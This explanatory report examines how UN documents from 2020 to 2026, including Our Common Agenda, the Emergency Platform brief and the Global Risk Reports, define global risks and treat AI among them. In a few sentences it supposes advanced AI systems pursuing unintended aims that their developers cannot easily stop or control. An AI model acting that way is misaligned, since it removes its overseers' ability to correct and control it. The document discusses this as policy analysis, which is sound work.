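# AI in the United Nations' work on global catastrophic risk and foresight, 2020–2026

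## What the UN means by a global risk, and what its documents can do

For most of its history, the United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 states, has dealt with large dangers one at a time, through separate bodies and agreements for disease, nuclear weapons and the climate. Since 2020, prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, it has also tried to build a general capacity to foresee and respond to anything that might harm a large part of humanity. In September 2020, heads of state and government issued a declaration for the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary, promising to prepare better for health emergencies and "other challenges and crises".

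Secretary-General António Guterres, who heads the UN's staff, took up that promise in a report, *Our Common Agenda* (2021), and again in a policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). In the brief he proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, agencies and others together in a worldwide crisis, with no permanent staff or headquarters. In September 2024 governments adopted the Pact for the Future, with a Declaration on Future Generations as one of its annexes. Two Global Risk Reports followed, based on surveys from 2024 and 2026. In this work, artificial intelligence (AI) is one danger among many, alongside pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons.

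### The terms

The UN has adopted no official definition of a global risk. United Nations (2025) acknowledged this in an annex to the first Global Risk Report and gave a working definition for that report only: an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". The definition sets no number for "significant" or "large", so one reader could correctly take "a large portion of humanity" to mean a tenth of the world's people and another could take it to mean half. The word "condition" extends the definition to slow or continuing harms such as pollution, and people who took the survey could answer that a risk was already occurring.

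The questionnaire used almost the same wording, except that it described the event as "uncertain". Its question about likelihood was narrower and left out the planet. Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050.

The World Economic Forum's similarly named *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of "global GDP, population or natural resources". This definition is looser than the UN's because a purely economic loss would meet it, but the difference is small in practice. The UN's own list of 28 risks includes a global financial crisis and a long period of economic stagnation.

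Researchers use stricter definitions than the UN. They define a *global catastrophic risk* as a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, and an *existential risk* as a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild, so it would not be existential. Economic stagnation would hardly count as either. AI's presence on a UN list of global risks therefore does not by itself show whether anyone at the UN thought AI could kill millions of people. The wording of the harm is better evidence of that.

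Unlike a risk, which may never come about, a shock has already happened. In its 2023 brief, the UN described a *complex global shock* as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and leads to secondary effects in several sectors. Guterres gave two examples, the COVID-19 pandemic and the rise in the cost of living in 2022, when problems in food, energy and finance worsened one another and affected over a billion people. Both parts of this description must apply. A crisis confined to one sector may need only that sector's specialists, and a local, national or regional disaster without global consequences would "not necessarily" count. A slow deterioration does not fit easily either, because the description covers events rather than ongoing conditions. Climate change is thus a global risk that could produce complex global shocks, such as a run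 of failed harvests, without itself being one.

*Strategic foresight* is the structured study of possible futures, through scenarios and similar methods, to inform decisions now. A forecaster puts a probability on an outcome, whereas a scenario writer supposes that something happens and works out what would follow and who could have acted earlier. The UN Futures Lab, the organisation's foresight network, built four scenarios for the first Global Risk Report, where the United Nations stated that they "are not predictions of the future".

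### What each kind of document can do

A report or policy brief by the Secretary-General is a proposal. Guterres presented the 2023 brief as one of the contributions that governments had invited him to make to the Summit of the Future, the September 2024 meeting at which they adopted the Pact. In it he asked the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, for standing authority to convene the Emergency Platform, because he could not grant himself that authority. His staff drafts such texts and he decides the final wording, but governments can press him beforehand. In informal consultations, delegations had asked for more clarity about the platform's funding, membership, scope and activation criteria, and the brief was partly his answer to them.

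The Secretary-General can also do some things without first getting permission. In April 2022 he convened a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, and the Assembly welcomed the initiative in a resolution the next month. He therefore writes "I propose" about actions that other people must decide on, and "I commit" usually about work his own staff will do.

The first Global Risk Report records opinions collected in a survey. A unit in the Secretary-General's executive office wrote it, with support from the Futures Lab, the UN's disaster-risk office, the National University of Singapore and the University of Denver. UN officials also chose the list of risks that respondents were asked about. More than 20 specialists from across the UN system reviewed the list, and two committees of senior officials under the Secretary-General approved it. Governments took part mainly as respondents,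 and 83 of the 193 member states submitted official responses that remained after data cleaning. Governments do not have to accept the report's rankings, and they could not vote to remove a definition.

The UN cautioned in the second edition that "the rankings in this report measure perceptions of risk", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), the UN also warned that environmental risks that had fallen in the rankings had become less visible, which did not mean they were less dangerous. It added that issues that draw less attention often lose funding. A survey of opinion can therefore have practical effects even though it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

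The first edition has 2024 in its title because its survey ran from February to May of that year, but the UN released it only in July 2025 (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, 2025). Its opinions about AI were therefore more than a year old when the public could read them, a long time for that subject. The survey for the second edition ran from 19 February to 24 April 2026, and the report came out on 15 September.

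Governments' diplomats negotiate the text of General Assembly resolutions. Any delegation can ask for a change, and each state has one vote. According to a guide to Assembly documents by UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, important questions such as peace and security, the admission of members and the budget require two thirds of the votes, while others require a simple majority. The Assembly can also adopt a text without a vote. The guide adds that Assembly decisions have no legally binding force for governments, but they carry "the weight of world opinion".

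The Institut de Droit International (1987), a learned society of international lawyers, concluded that the UN Charter gives the General Assembly no power to make rules that bind states in their dealings with each other, though its recommendations may help international law to develop. The *Soft Law* entry in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law adds that some obligations may arise, depending on the body that adopts a resolution and on the resolution's form and content. The Assembly does have power within the UN, because it sets the budget and can instruct subordinate bodies. A request to the Secretary-General may therefore produce results sooner than a call for governments to do the same thing.

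The Pact for the Future is a resolution of this kind. No court will enforce it, but it commits governments politically, because those that agreed to its text can expect other states, journalists and campaigners to quote it back to them.

Treaties bind only the states that join them. Governments negotiate the text, each state decides whether to become a party, and the parties control any later amendments. The Paris Agreement on climate change is one example, and how far treaties cover the other dangers varies a good deal. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can also create obligations. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, lists the Council's resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, as the exception to the rule that UN resolutions are recommendations.

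An idea usually gains weight as it passes from a policy brief into a resolution, but it may lose precision. The Practical Guide attributes the lack of legal obligation in many resolutions to the vague terms that diplomats choose to reach consensus. Precise recommendations, by contrast, can have an impact. Comparing drafts with final texts is therefore useful. If an early draft names a danger and the adopted version has only a general phrase, somebody in the negotiation probably wanted the change, or at least nobody cared enough to resist it, though the drafts alone rarely show which.

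### Whether advanced AI belongs among the catastrophic risks

Researchers who think so are concerned with *advanced AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They argue that developers can deploy one such system in many countries and industries at once, so any dangerous ability or hidden fault would spread with it. People might use it to design a pathogen or attack power grids. A system might also pursue aims its makers did not intend, in ways they could not easily stop. Part of this concern now appears in standard lists of global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), published by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization that has worked on such risks since 2012, has a chapter on AI in military decision-making alongside chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. The chapter reflects one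 foundation's editorial choice and covers only military uses, so it lends little support to the broader worry about general-purpose systems.

The main doubt is about evidence. In the climate chapter of the same publication, the Global Challenges Foundation could cite measurements showing that the global mean temperature in 2024 was 1.55°C above the pre-industrial average and that every year of the decade ending in 2024 ranked among the warmest on record. No AI system has caused worldwide harm, and there is no comparable series of measurements from which to extrapolate. The lack of a precedent doesn't settle the matter, since no asteroid has struck a modern civilisation either. But astronomers can calculate orbits and impact energies, while researchers still disagree about how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. Some critics add that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms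 that AI already causes, such as bias and growing inequality. The UN's survey definition of AI risk consists largely of such harms.

### Four questions, with an earthquake as the example

We can compare how these very different documents treat a danger by asking four questions: whether the risk is named, how its harm is described, who is told to act, and what triggers action. Earthquakes are a useful example because nobody disputes that they happen or that they kill people.

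The first Global Risk Report names earthquakes but gives them no entry of their own. It groups them with volcanic activity and changing weather under "Large-Scale Natural Hazard Risks". Risks are often named this way, as examples within a wider category, but this is weak evidence of how the United Nations rates the individual risk. A high score for the category could owe more to floods and heatwaves than to earthquakes.

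The harm in that entry is the potential for "widespread damage, disruption, or loss", with no threshold of deaths and no mention of long-term collapse. The wording could describe a costly storm or a disaster that killed a million people, and readers cannot tell from the survey's severity ratings, from 1 to 7, which of these the respondents had in mind.

The report gives almost no direction on who should act on earthquakes. It ends with three commitments by Guterres: a team on false information, operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, and a second edition by December 2026. None concerns earthquakes in particular. Respondents chose which kinds of actor could best deal with each risk they had to consider, and across all 28 risks they favoured joint action by governments, but these opinions do not instruct anyone to act. Such instructions are in resolutions and treaties.

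The promised procedures would apply to an earthquake only if it amounted to a complex global shock, as described in the 2023 brief. An earthquake that destroys several towns in one country may kill tens of thousands of people and still not qualify, because its consequences are not global. It might qualify if it closed a port and a group of factories on which industries elsewhere depend, causing shortages and price rises on other continents. The United Nations set no numerical threshold between the two cases, so the decision is left to whoever has the authority to make it.

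People have already differed over which events count as complex global shocks. In his March 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that the century had seen "at least two", the pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis. He did not mention the earthquakes that had struck Syria and Türkiye that February. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen counted them among recent examples of "such complex shocks" in a commentary on the brief for the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington.

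## 2020–2021: Our Common Agenda and its proposals on extreme risks

World leaders marked the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary on 21 September 2020 mostly by recorded video because of COVID-19, while Guterres spoke in a sparsely filled Assembly Hall. The UN General Assembly adopted the five-page *Declaration on the commemoration of the seventy-fifth anniversary of the United Nations* (2020) without a vote, as resolution 75/1. Qatar and Sweden led the negotiations, which the Jamaica Observer's *UN marks 75th anniversary today* (2020) described as "sometimes heated".

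In paragraph 18, the last of the declaration's twelve commitments, governments admitted that the pandemic "caught us off guard" and promised to prepare for other kinds of crisis as well. They were specific only about health, calling for faster development of vaccines, medicines and medical equipment, at prices every country could afford. For other crises, they offered cooperation and shared experience in general terms.

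The declaration that governments adopted for the UN's 75th anniversary does not mention AI. Its commitment on digital cooperation, in paragraph 13, addresses the misuse of technologies to divide countries, undermine human rights or worsen inequality. The word "nuclear" is missing too, although governments agreed that arms control and disarmament agreements should be upheld. Guterres was more direct in his speech that day. He warned that nuclear weapons remained on hair-trigger alert and that new technologies had brought new threats as well as opportunities, according to the UN's account of the meeting, *World Leaders Adopt Declaration Promising Safer, More Resilient World for Future Generations*.

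Paragraph 20 of the UN's 75th anniversary declaration was procedural, but it turned out to be the most consequential. In it, governments asked the Secretary-General to report back within a year with recommendations "to respond to current and future challenges", without limiting the subjects he could cover. Before writing, he invited every government to send its views, met their representatives in December 2020 and July 2021, and collected papers from academics, young people and campaigners. His staff could also draw on an online survey that over 1.5 million people had answered for the anniversary.

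### Why COVID-19 became the model

Governments had negotiated the declaration during the pandemic's first months, and it called COVID-19 the largest global challenge in the UN's history. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the anniversary meeting that 2020 had arranged "such a powerful crash test for the world". Guterres was still making the same case when he launched his report on 10 September 2021, telling the Assembly that "COVID-19 is a wake-up call - and we are oversleeping" (Kazinform, *UN chief launches Our Common Agenda featuring enhanced multilateralism*).

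The pandemic had also done damage far outside medicine. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Guterres estimated that the world economy had shrunk by 3.5 per cent in 2020 and that 124 million more people had fallen into extreme poverty. Some 2.37 billion people lacked adequate food, almost 320 million more than a year earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, could advise on the virus, but no agency was responsible for bringing together everyone who had to deal with all these effects.

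Guterres attributed much of the damage to failures of cooperation. Governments had ignored warnings of a possible pandemic, he wrote, and had then competed for vaccines. By mid-July 2021, health workers had given about 3.4 billion doses, but the world needed over 11 billion to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people. He wrote that an adequate worldwide vaccination drive would cost $50 billion and add $9 trillion to the world economy by 2025. Governments couldn't agree on such a drive during the emergency, even with that expected return, so he could reasonably argue that they should settle some procedures beforehand.

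Earlier crises had also led to reforms, but mostly in the sector that had just failed. The United Nations listed several in its 2023 brief on the Emergency Platform: humanitarian agencies changed how they coordinated relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami and again after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, the heads of government of the Group of 20 large economies began meeting during the 2008 financial crisis, and WHO created an emergencies programme after the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Guterres wanted to avoid preparing only for a repeat of the last disaster, so he wrote in paragraph 99 of *Our Common Agenda* that any new measures should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis".

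A pandemic is an awkward model for some other dangers. Laboratories can identify a virus, ministries can count deaths, and WHO has a procedure for declaring an international emergency. If an AI system failed dangerously, engineers might disagree about whether it had failed, and a private company might hold most of the evidence. Guterres included companies and research bodies among those he wanted to convene in a crisis, which would help with access to evidence, but he did not discuss how to recognise a crisis when its existence was disputed.

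### The passages on extreme risks

The section on major risks takes up five of the 131 numbered paragraphs in *Our Common Agenda*, from 97 to 101. Most of the report concerns other subjects, including poverty, human rights, education and taxation. Guterres described it mainly as a way to speed up work on existing agreements, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that governments had set for 2030.

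The passage on extreme risks in Our Common Agenda begins with nuclear weapons, with which, Guterres wrote, "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". He then wrote that technological advances, accelerating climate change and the rise in diseases that pass from animals to people meant that "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" were now present on several fronts. He gave no probabilities or time frame.

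In paragraph 98, he called for better definitions of these risks, but said that governments could not wait for agreement on them before acting. He appealed to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. He also argued that preparation costs little compared with the losses from a disaster. The vaccine figures support that argument for pandemics. The argument is harder to apply to a danger whose likelihood nobody can estimate, because governments then have no obvious way to decide how much preparation is enough, or which of several such dangers to spend money on.

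Guterres used the terms loosely. In paragraph 26, he wrote that the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale and undermine scientific facts "is an existential risk to humanity". On the researchers' definition, that would mean that disinformation could by itself cause extinction or a permanent collapse. It could much more plausibly make other dangers worse, for example by persuading people to refuse a vaccine. The only other specific danger he described as "existential" was nuclear weapons, although he wrote in the summary that the effects of climate change "threaten our very existence".

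Researchers on existential risk nevertheless welcomed the language. A week after the launch, Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) summarised the report for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. They wrote that the report appeared to signal "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN". They also noticed the term "long-termism", which Guterres used in paragraph 56 to mean weighing the distant future in present decisions. In philosophy, "longtermism" usually means the stronger claim that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time, which Guterres did not argue.

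### What he proposed

Two proposals were meant to help governments anticipate dangers. A Futures Lab would bring together the UN's foresight specialists, assess the future effects of major policies, report on catastrophic risks and help interested governments build the same skills. It would also support a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report. Guterres wanted the UN to present this report to governments every five years, but the second edition came out little more than a year after the first. He also wrote that the report should be linked to arrangements for governing the risks it identified, so that it would lead to action.

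The Emergency Platform would be triggered "automatically" once a crisis was large enough, whatever its cause, and would bring governments together with UN agencies, lenders such as the International Monetary Fund, companies, scientists and civil society. In paragraph 101, Guterres listed the questions that the platform's terms of reference would have to settle, including the criteria for starting and ending it, who would take part and who would pay, but he did not propose answers in 2021.

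Three more proposals addressed a different concern, that people not yet born have no say in decisions that will affect them. The UN expected 10.9 billion births over the rest of the century, mostly in Africa and Asia. Guterres proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations to represent their interests within the UN and to governments, an idea his predecessor had raised in 2013. He also proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, which would set out what present generations owe later ones and create a way to monitor whether governments acted on it. An earlier declaration by UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, already recognised such responsibilities, but he complained that recognition had not necessarily led to meaningful steps.

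The most ambitious idea involved the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ of the UN that supervised territories moving towards self-government until it suspended its activities in 1994. In paragraph 125, Guterres invited governments to turn it into a forum that would deliberate on behalf of future generations and advise on "managing global public risks", among other tasks. This would require far more from governments than adding an office to the UN's own staff, and he acknowledged that decisions about the principal organs were theirs.

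Governments were to decide on much of this at the Summit of the Future. Guterres suggested holding it in September 2023, after a board led by former heads of state and government had advised on where international governance most needed improvement. He listed seven possible subjects for separate high-level tracks, including major risks and the Emergency Platform, future generations and the declaration on them, and digital technology. AI regulation belonged to the digital track, so under this plan negotiators could have settled the arrangements for AI separately from those for catastrophic risk.

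### Where artificial intelligence appears

The phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs in two numbered paragraphs of *Our Common Agenda*. In paragraph 41, Guterres listed challenges that develop over several human lifetimes, including global warming, "managing new technologies such as artificial intelligence and gene editing", and the ageing of populations. His point was that political and economic incentives favour the short term, and he did not explain what might go wrong with AI.

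In paragraph 93, Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for the internet that governments, companies and civil society would agree on. At the end of a list covering internet access, personal data, human rights online and misleading content, he added that the compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" to keep it "aligned with shared global values". Researchers on advanced AI use "aligned" for systems that pursue the aims people intend, but nothing in the surrounding text suggests that Guterres meant the word in that technical sense.

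The report addresses military uses of AI separately. In paragraph 89(a), under the heading "Reducing strategic risks", the Secretary-General called for internationally agreed limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The same subparagraph covers nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. This is the closest the report comes to linking a specific use of AI with extreme risks, but it concerns weapons that governments would choose to build and use, not general-purpose systems.

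In a table at the front of the report's designed edition, the UN arranged the main proposals under the twelve commitments of 2020. AI regulation is under digital cooperation, and autonomous weapons are under peace. "Be prepared", the commitment that covers the Emergency Platform and the Global Risk Report, has a long list of proposals on public health and none on AI.

The same edition contrasts two futures, "breakdown" and "breakthrough". In the first, COVID-19 keeps mutating, rich countries hoard vaccines, global warming passes 2°C, and over a billion people live with life-threatening heat. Technology "fuels division", and people invent new kinds of warfare faster than new ways of making peace. In the second, the world can produce vaccines against a new pandemic within 100 days. The United Nations did not mention AI in either future.

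Paragraph 99 may include AI without naming it. In it, Guterres gave examples of what the next extreme event might be: another pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, or "technological or scientific developments gone awry" for lack of effective ethical rules and regulation. At the launch, he similarly warned that technology was moving ahead "without guard rails" (United Nations, 2021). AI fits both descriptions, and Guterres called for its regulation in paragraph 93.

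But so does gene editing, which he had paired with AI in paragraph 41, and he specifically named biological attacks and cyberattacks in the same sentence. The report also came out more than a year before the release of ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a common subject of political debate. At most, the text supports reading AI as one possible example of a category he left open, and it doesn't show whether he had AI in mind.

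### The four questions in 2021

The numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs of the official text, A/75/982.

| | AI | Pandemics | Climate change | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the risk named?** | As a technology (41, 93) and, in effect, as autonomous weapons (89(a)). Not among the extreme risks, unless "developments gone awry" covers it (99) | Yes, as a possible next extreme event (99), with a section of its own (64–71) | Yes, as a driver of extreme risks (97), with a section of its own (78–87) | Yes, as the first example of an existential risk (97) and as a possible next event (99) |
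| **How is its harm described?** | Hardly at all. AI needs "managing" (41) and should fit shared values (93) | Costs that will last for generations (64) and deep social effects (71) | Irreversible thresholds and crises that could take centuries or longer to reverse (78) | Human extinction (97) |
| **Who is told to act?** | Governments, the UN, companies and civil society, which "could" agree on a compact (93); governments on weapons (89(a)) | Governments, vaccine manufacturers and WHO, with specific requests for each (67–70) | Governments, lenders and companies, with targets for 2030 and 2050 (78–85) | Governments, through stronger promises of non-use and a time frame for elimination (89(a)) |
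| **What triggers action?** | Nothing specific; the Emergency Platform if the crisis were large enough (99, 101) | WHO's emergency declaration, with the platform as a complement (69) | A review of progress every five years (82); the platform for a sudden disaster (99, 101) | Nothing specific; the platform after a "nuclear event" (99, 101) |

Guterres's requests to governments were not always detailed, even where he described grave harm. He wrote of extinction when discussing nuclear weapons, but his requests on them take up part of one subparagraph. He could be much more exact on climate change because the Paris Agreement already had a temperature goal, national plans and a timetable, so he could ask governments to do more of what they had promised. AI had no comparable treaty, and he put his suggestion in the conditional.

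The platform was supposed to be neutral between crises, but Our Common Agenda also discussed it unevenly. Guterres explained in paragraph 69 how it would work alongside WHO in a pandemic, and in paragraph 77 he offered it for economic crises. The paragraph on AI regulation did not mention the platform, although an AI disaster would have qualified on the same terms as any other crisis.

### How governments responded in 2022

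The Assembly discussed the proposals in informal consultations after the launch. The main account of delegations' views on the Emergency Platform is the 2023 United Nations brief, in which Guterres wrote that they "viewed the proposal for an Emergency Platform positively". He was summarising the reaction to his own idea and named no governments, so the brief does not show how broad the support was or who had doubts.

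He also reported that delegations asked for details of how the platform would work and wanted it to fit with existing mechanisms without duplicating other UN processes. Governments often make such requests when considering a new UN arrangement. The reason may be a practical worry about overlapping meetings or a reluctance to give the Secretary-General more authority. Guterres addressed the worry about overlap in 2023, writing that the platform would use existing emergency mechanisms and "not displace them in any way".

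His summary does not mention AI, and the proposal gave delegations little reason to raise it. The criteria they asked about were to apply to every kind of crisis. Governments did not approve the platform at this stage, but they invited him to develop it for the Summit of the Future, which they scheduled for 2024, a year later than he had suggested.

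## 2022–2023: The Emergency Platform proposal, and where the policy briefs put AI

Between March and July 2023, Guterres published eleven policy briefs to help governments prepare for the Summit of the Future. In the second, on the Emergency Platform, he tried to answer the questions delegations had raised about his 2021 proposal. The official French version, the United Nations' *Notre Programme commun* (2023), is dated 15 February. He launched the brief on 9 March together with one on future generations, according to a summary by Elena Kosolapova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

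By then the Secretary-General had reactions from 25 General Assembly discussions of *Our Common Agenda*, by the United Nations' count, and from discussions of the platform with regional groups of governments and civil society organisations. The cost-of-living crisis of 2022 had also given him a second worldwide emergency to learn from, very different from COVID-19.

### The two examples he counted

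The pandemic met both conditions in Guterres's definition of a complex global shock, because it caused severe disruption worldwide and had secondary effects in several sectors. In the charts of the brief's Spanish edition, *Reforzar la respuesta internacional en caso de crisis mundiales complejas* (2023), the UN attributed 15 million deaths to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 and reported that 147 million children had missed more than half of their classroom teaching in those two years.

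The cost-of-living crisis is a less obvious case, because it is hard to point to the "event" that the definition requires. A diagram in the brief shows how food, crude oil, natural gas, fertiliser, shipping and interest rates affected one another. When gas prices rise, for instance, fertiliser becomes more expensive, and farmers who use less of it harvest less food. Guterres counted this chain of price rises as the shock, rather than Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had set off much of it. He did not give a reason, but the choice may have been convenient, since governments that disagreed about the war could still agree that people needed affordable food.

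Hoffman (2024), who supported the platform, counted the global financial crisis of 2008–2009 as a third formative case in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a paper for the Stimson Center. He also linked the food crisis directly to the war. He thought that the wars in Sudan, Myanmar, Yemen and Gaza might not qualify, because their effects were more confined to particular territories. In Sudan alone, 25 million people needed help, so the definition could exclude a country whose people are starving.

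### How a platform would start, run and end

A chart in the United Nations brief divides the process into five stages, from assessing the crisis to delivering a response. Guterres suggested four factors for the assessment:

- **Severity:** how many people the crisis harms, and how far it damages the world economy or the environment.
- **Reach:** how many people, countries or regions feel its primary or secondary effects.
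- **Complexity:** whether the response needs cooperation across several sectors and kinds of organisation.
- **Existing mechanisms:** whether a specialised body could cope by itself, and whether a platform could give that body more political support.

Guterres gave the factors no weights and wrote only that the decision "could include" them. According to Hoffman, Guterres deliberately set no numerical thresholds because he thought such figures could mislead. Some critics wanted fixed figures that would trigger the platform automatically, to keep politics out of the decision. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen disagreed, and summarised an argument from a Stimson Center report that an "automatic trigger" would not suit a platform meant to deal with uncertainty. Their position is easier to defend because the proposal covers such different crises. A threshold of deaths might work for epidemics, but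 it would miss a collapse of the world's payment systems, and it is difficult to think of one figure that would suit both.

Before deciding, the Secretary-General would be required by the brief to consult the President of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities or regional organisations, and the UN agencies and international lenders responsible for the sectors concerned. He would consult the President of the Security Council "as appropriate". None of them could veto his decision.

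Guterres asked the Assembly for "a standing authority to convene and operationalize automatically" a platform when a shock was large enough. The word "automatically", which he kept from 2021, fits awkwardly with the process he described, in which one person would decide after several consultations. He most likely meant that the Assembly would vote once, in advance, and he would not need a new vote for each crisis. In 2022 he had shown that he could act first and receive the Assembly's approval afterwards, but a standing authority would have made him less dependent on its support at the time.

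Once the Secretary-General had convened a platform, he would choose the participants and ask them to commit money or technical resources, to lobby others, or to make a significant change of policy. Participants would have to accept accountability for their commitments, although Guterres proposed no penalty for failing to meet them. UN agencies and international lenders were to report to him on their part in the response while remaining "fully accountable" to their own governing bodies. If he and a governing body disagreed, the governing body would presumably prevail.

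Organisations with the right expertise would lend specialists to the platform. The UN would prepare a roster and sign agreements with their employers beforehand, so that the specialists could start at once. The specialists would form a team to write a response strategy and supply the platform with data and analysis. Existing budgets would cover the initial running costs, after which UN bodies and others would be asked to contribute. Any larger sums for the response itself would have to be raised separately, depending on the crisis.

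Hoffman recorded the objection that without new money the platform would be closer to public relations than to a serious commitment. By his figures, donors already left more than a third of the UN's humanitarian appeals unfunded. The 2022 crisis group is some evidence that a convening body can still be useful, since its work on food brought in commodity traders, producers and trade unions as well as governments. But a meeting cannot make up for a shortage of grain or vaccines if no participant is willing to pay for them.

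Each platform would run for a finite period, which the Secretary-General could extend. He would report regularly to the Assembly, but the proposal gave the Assembly no vote on extensions and set no limit on their number. Hoffman and Richard Ponzio, in a commentary for the Stimson Center, agreed that the rules for closing a platform needed more discussion. Closing one too early could prolong a crisis, while keeping one open could take resources from other emergencies.

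The brief ends with 17 elements that governments might put in the Pact for the Future, including the standing authority, the duty to consult and respect for state sovereignty. UN staff would write the detailed operating protocols only after the Assembly had granted the authority. Governments would therefore have had to approve the platform before seeing those protocols, which gave cautious delegations a reason to object even if they supported the idea.

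### Seven kinds of shock, without AI or nuclear war

Guterres listed seven kinds of shock as "some of" those the world might face. The list differs from the examples of extreme events he had given in paragraph 99 of *Our Common Agenda*.

| Examples in 2021 | Nearest equivalent in the 2023 brief |
|---|---|
| Another pandemic | Pandemics with cascading secondary effects |
| A biological attack | High-impact events involving a biological agent, deliberate or accidental |
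| A cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Large-scale destructive or disruptive activity in cyberspace, or disruption of global digital connectivity |
| A fast-moving environmental disaster | Large-scale climatic or environmental events |
| A war | None |
| A nuclear event | None |
| Technological or scientific developments "gone awry" | None |
| None | Disrupted global flows of goods, people or finance |
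| None | A major event in outer space that disrupts critical systems on Earth |
| None | Unforeseen risks ("black swan" events) |

The words "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear" do not appear in the text of the United Nations brief. In the Spanish edition, one diagram shows the same seven kinds of shock, and the other charts do not mention AI or nuclear weapons either. Guterres came closest to mentioning AI when he said that "rapid technological advances", along with climate change and global interconnectedness, would make shocks more frequent.

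The list excludes neither danger. It mixes causes, such as a biological agent, with consequences, such as disrupted trade, so one event could fall under several headings. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, the result would count as a biological event. A nuclear war would disrupt trade and damage the environment on a huge scale. The "black swan" category, whose name Guterres took from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book about highly improbable events, could hold almost anything else. It describes nuclear war poorly, though, because governments have planned for one for decades and Guterres himself had named it in 2021.

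Guterres did not explain why he left them out, and neither did the commentators, so any explanation is an inference. Hoffman repeated the seven kinds of shock without noting the omission.

The most plausible explanation for the omission of nuclear weapons involves the Security Council, which has primary responsibility for peace and security and whose five permanent members all have nuclear weapons. Guterres promised that the platform would not duplicate the Council's role. Naming nuclear war as a reason to convene the platform would have made that promise harder to believe and invited opposition from states whose support he needed. War in general also disappeared from the list, which fits this explanation. But he planned to consult the Council's president when appropriate, so he did expect some shocks to involve international security.

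Some organisations linked to the UN discussed these subjects together. *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a United Nations University brief, raised nuclear weapons as a concern for the whole species while discussing the Summit's plans for foresight and emergency response. The Quaker UN Office (2023) supported the platform at a consultation on 16 March, but objected that the platform's policy brief did not consider how responding to shocks must also help to build peace.

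The omission of AI is harder to explain. AI may have been left to the negotiations on digital technology, but outer space and cyberspace are both among the seven shocks, even though outer space and digital cooperation had their own policy briefs in the same series. Timing could explain why the drafters did not add AI, because the French text is dated less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few diplomats had thought about general-purpose AI. It doesn't explain why they dropped technology "gone awry", which had been included in 2021. They may have thought that cyberspace and unforeseen events covered it.

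Apart from whether it names them, the brief treats pandemics, climate change, AI and nuclear weapons in nearly the same way. Guterres described harm mostly through its effects on development, poor people and women's rights, and the Secretary-General would act on the same four factors for every shock. He welcomed negotiations on a new international accord on pandemics and called for faster progress on the Paris Agreement on climate change, but he mentioned no agreement or negotiation on AI or nuclear weapons.

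### Can one procedure prepare for every danger?

A practical argument for a risk-agnostic platform, one designed to work for any kind of crisis, is that the next crisis is hard to predict. In September 2021, Guterres's examples of the next extreme event did not include a sudden rise in food and energy prices, but one came within months. A procedure designed around his list would have been ready for the wrong emergencies, whereas the group he improvised in April 2022 could bring together whoever was relevant. He argued in the 2023 brief that the type of the next shock was unknown and that the international machinery for several possible ones was "underdeveloped or non-existent".

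The general design also has few drawbacks when a specialised body already exists. In a pandemic, WHO would supply the epidemiologists and advise on treatment, and the platform would deal with the politics, trade and money, so its procedures would need little detail about viruses. For this reason, Guterres limited the platform to "high-level convening and advocacy" and left technical work to the agencies.

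This division of labour works less well for AI, because governments had given no UN agency a comparable mandate for AI emergencies, so someone would have to find the experts before the platform could coordinate them. A danger that nobody has named is also likely to have fewer people working on it, less data and no rehearsals. A procedure that applies equally to every crisis may therefore still leave the UN much better prepared for some than for others.

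The staff roster was to include expertise "across different types of shocks", so the UN could have added specialists in AI. But someone would have had to decide which types to cover, and the seven in the brief were the obvious place to start. The roster would probably have included specialists in cyberattacks, who might have understood how an AI system had entered a network without knowing how to tell whether its developer could still control it.

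Data collection presents a similar difficulty. Guterres's task team would begin gathering data and analysis only after he had convened a platform, and the severity and reach of a crisis can be judged only once it has begun to do harm, or at least looks certain to. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on Chinese and international practice, suggests that AI developers announce before any emergency how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would trigger a stronger response, and which security measures would follow. Developers would then repeat the tests at set intervals to track the danger.

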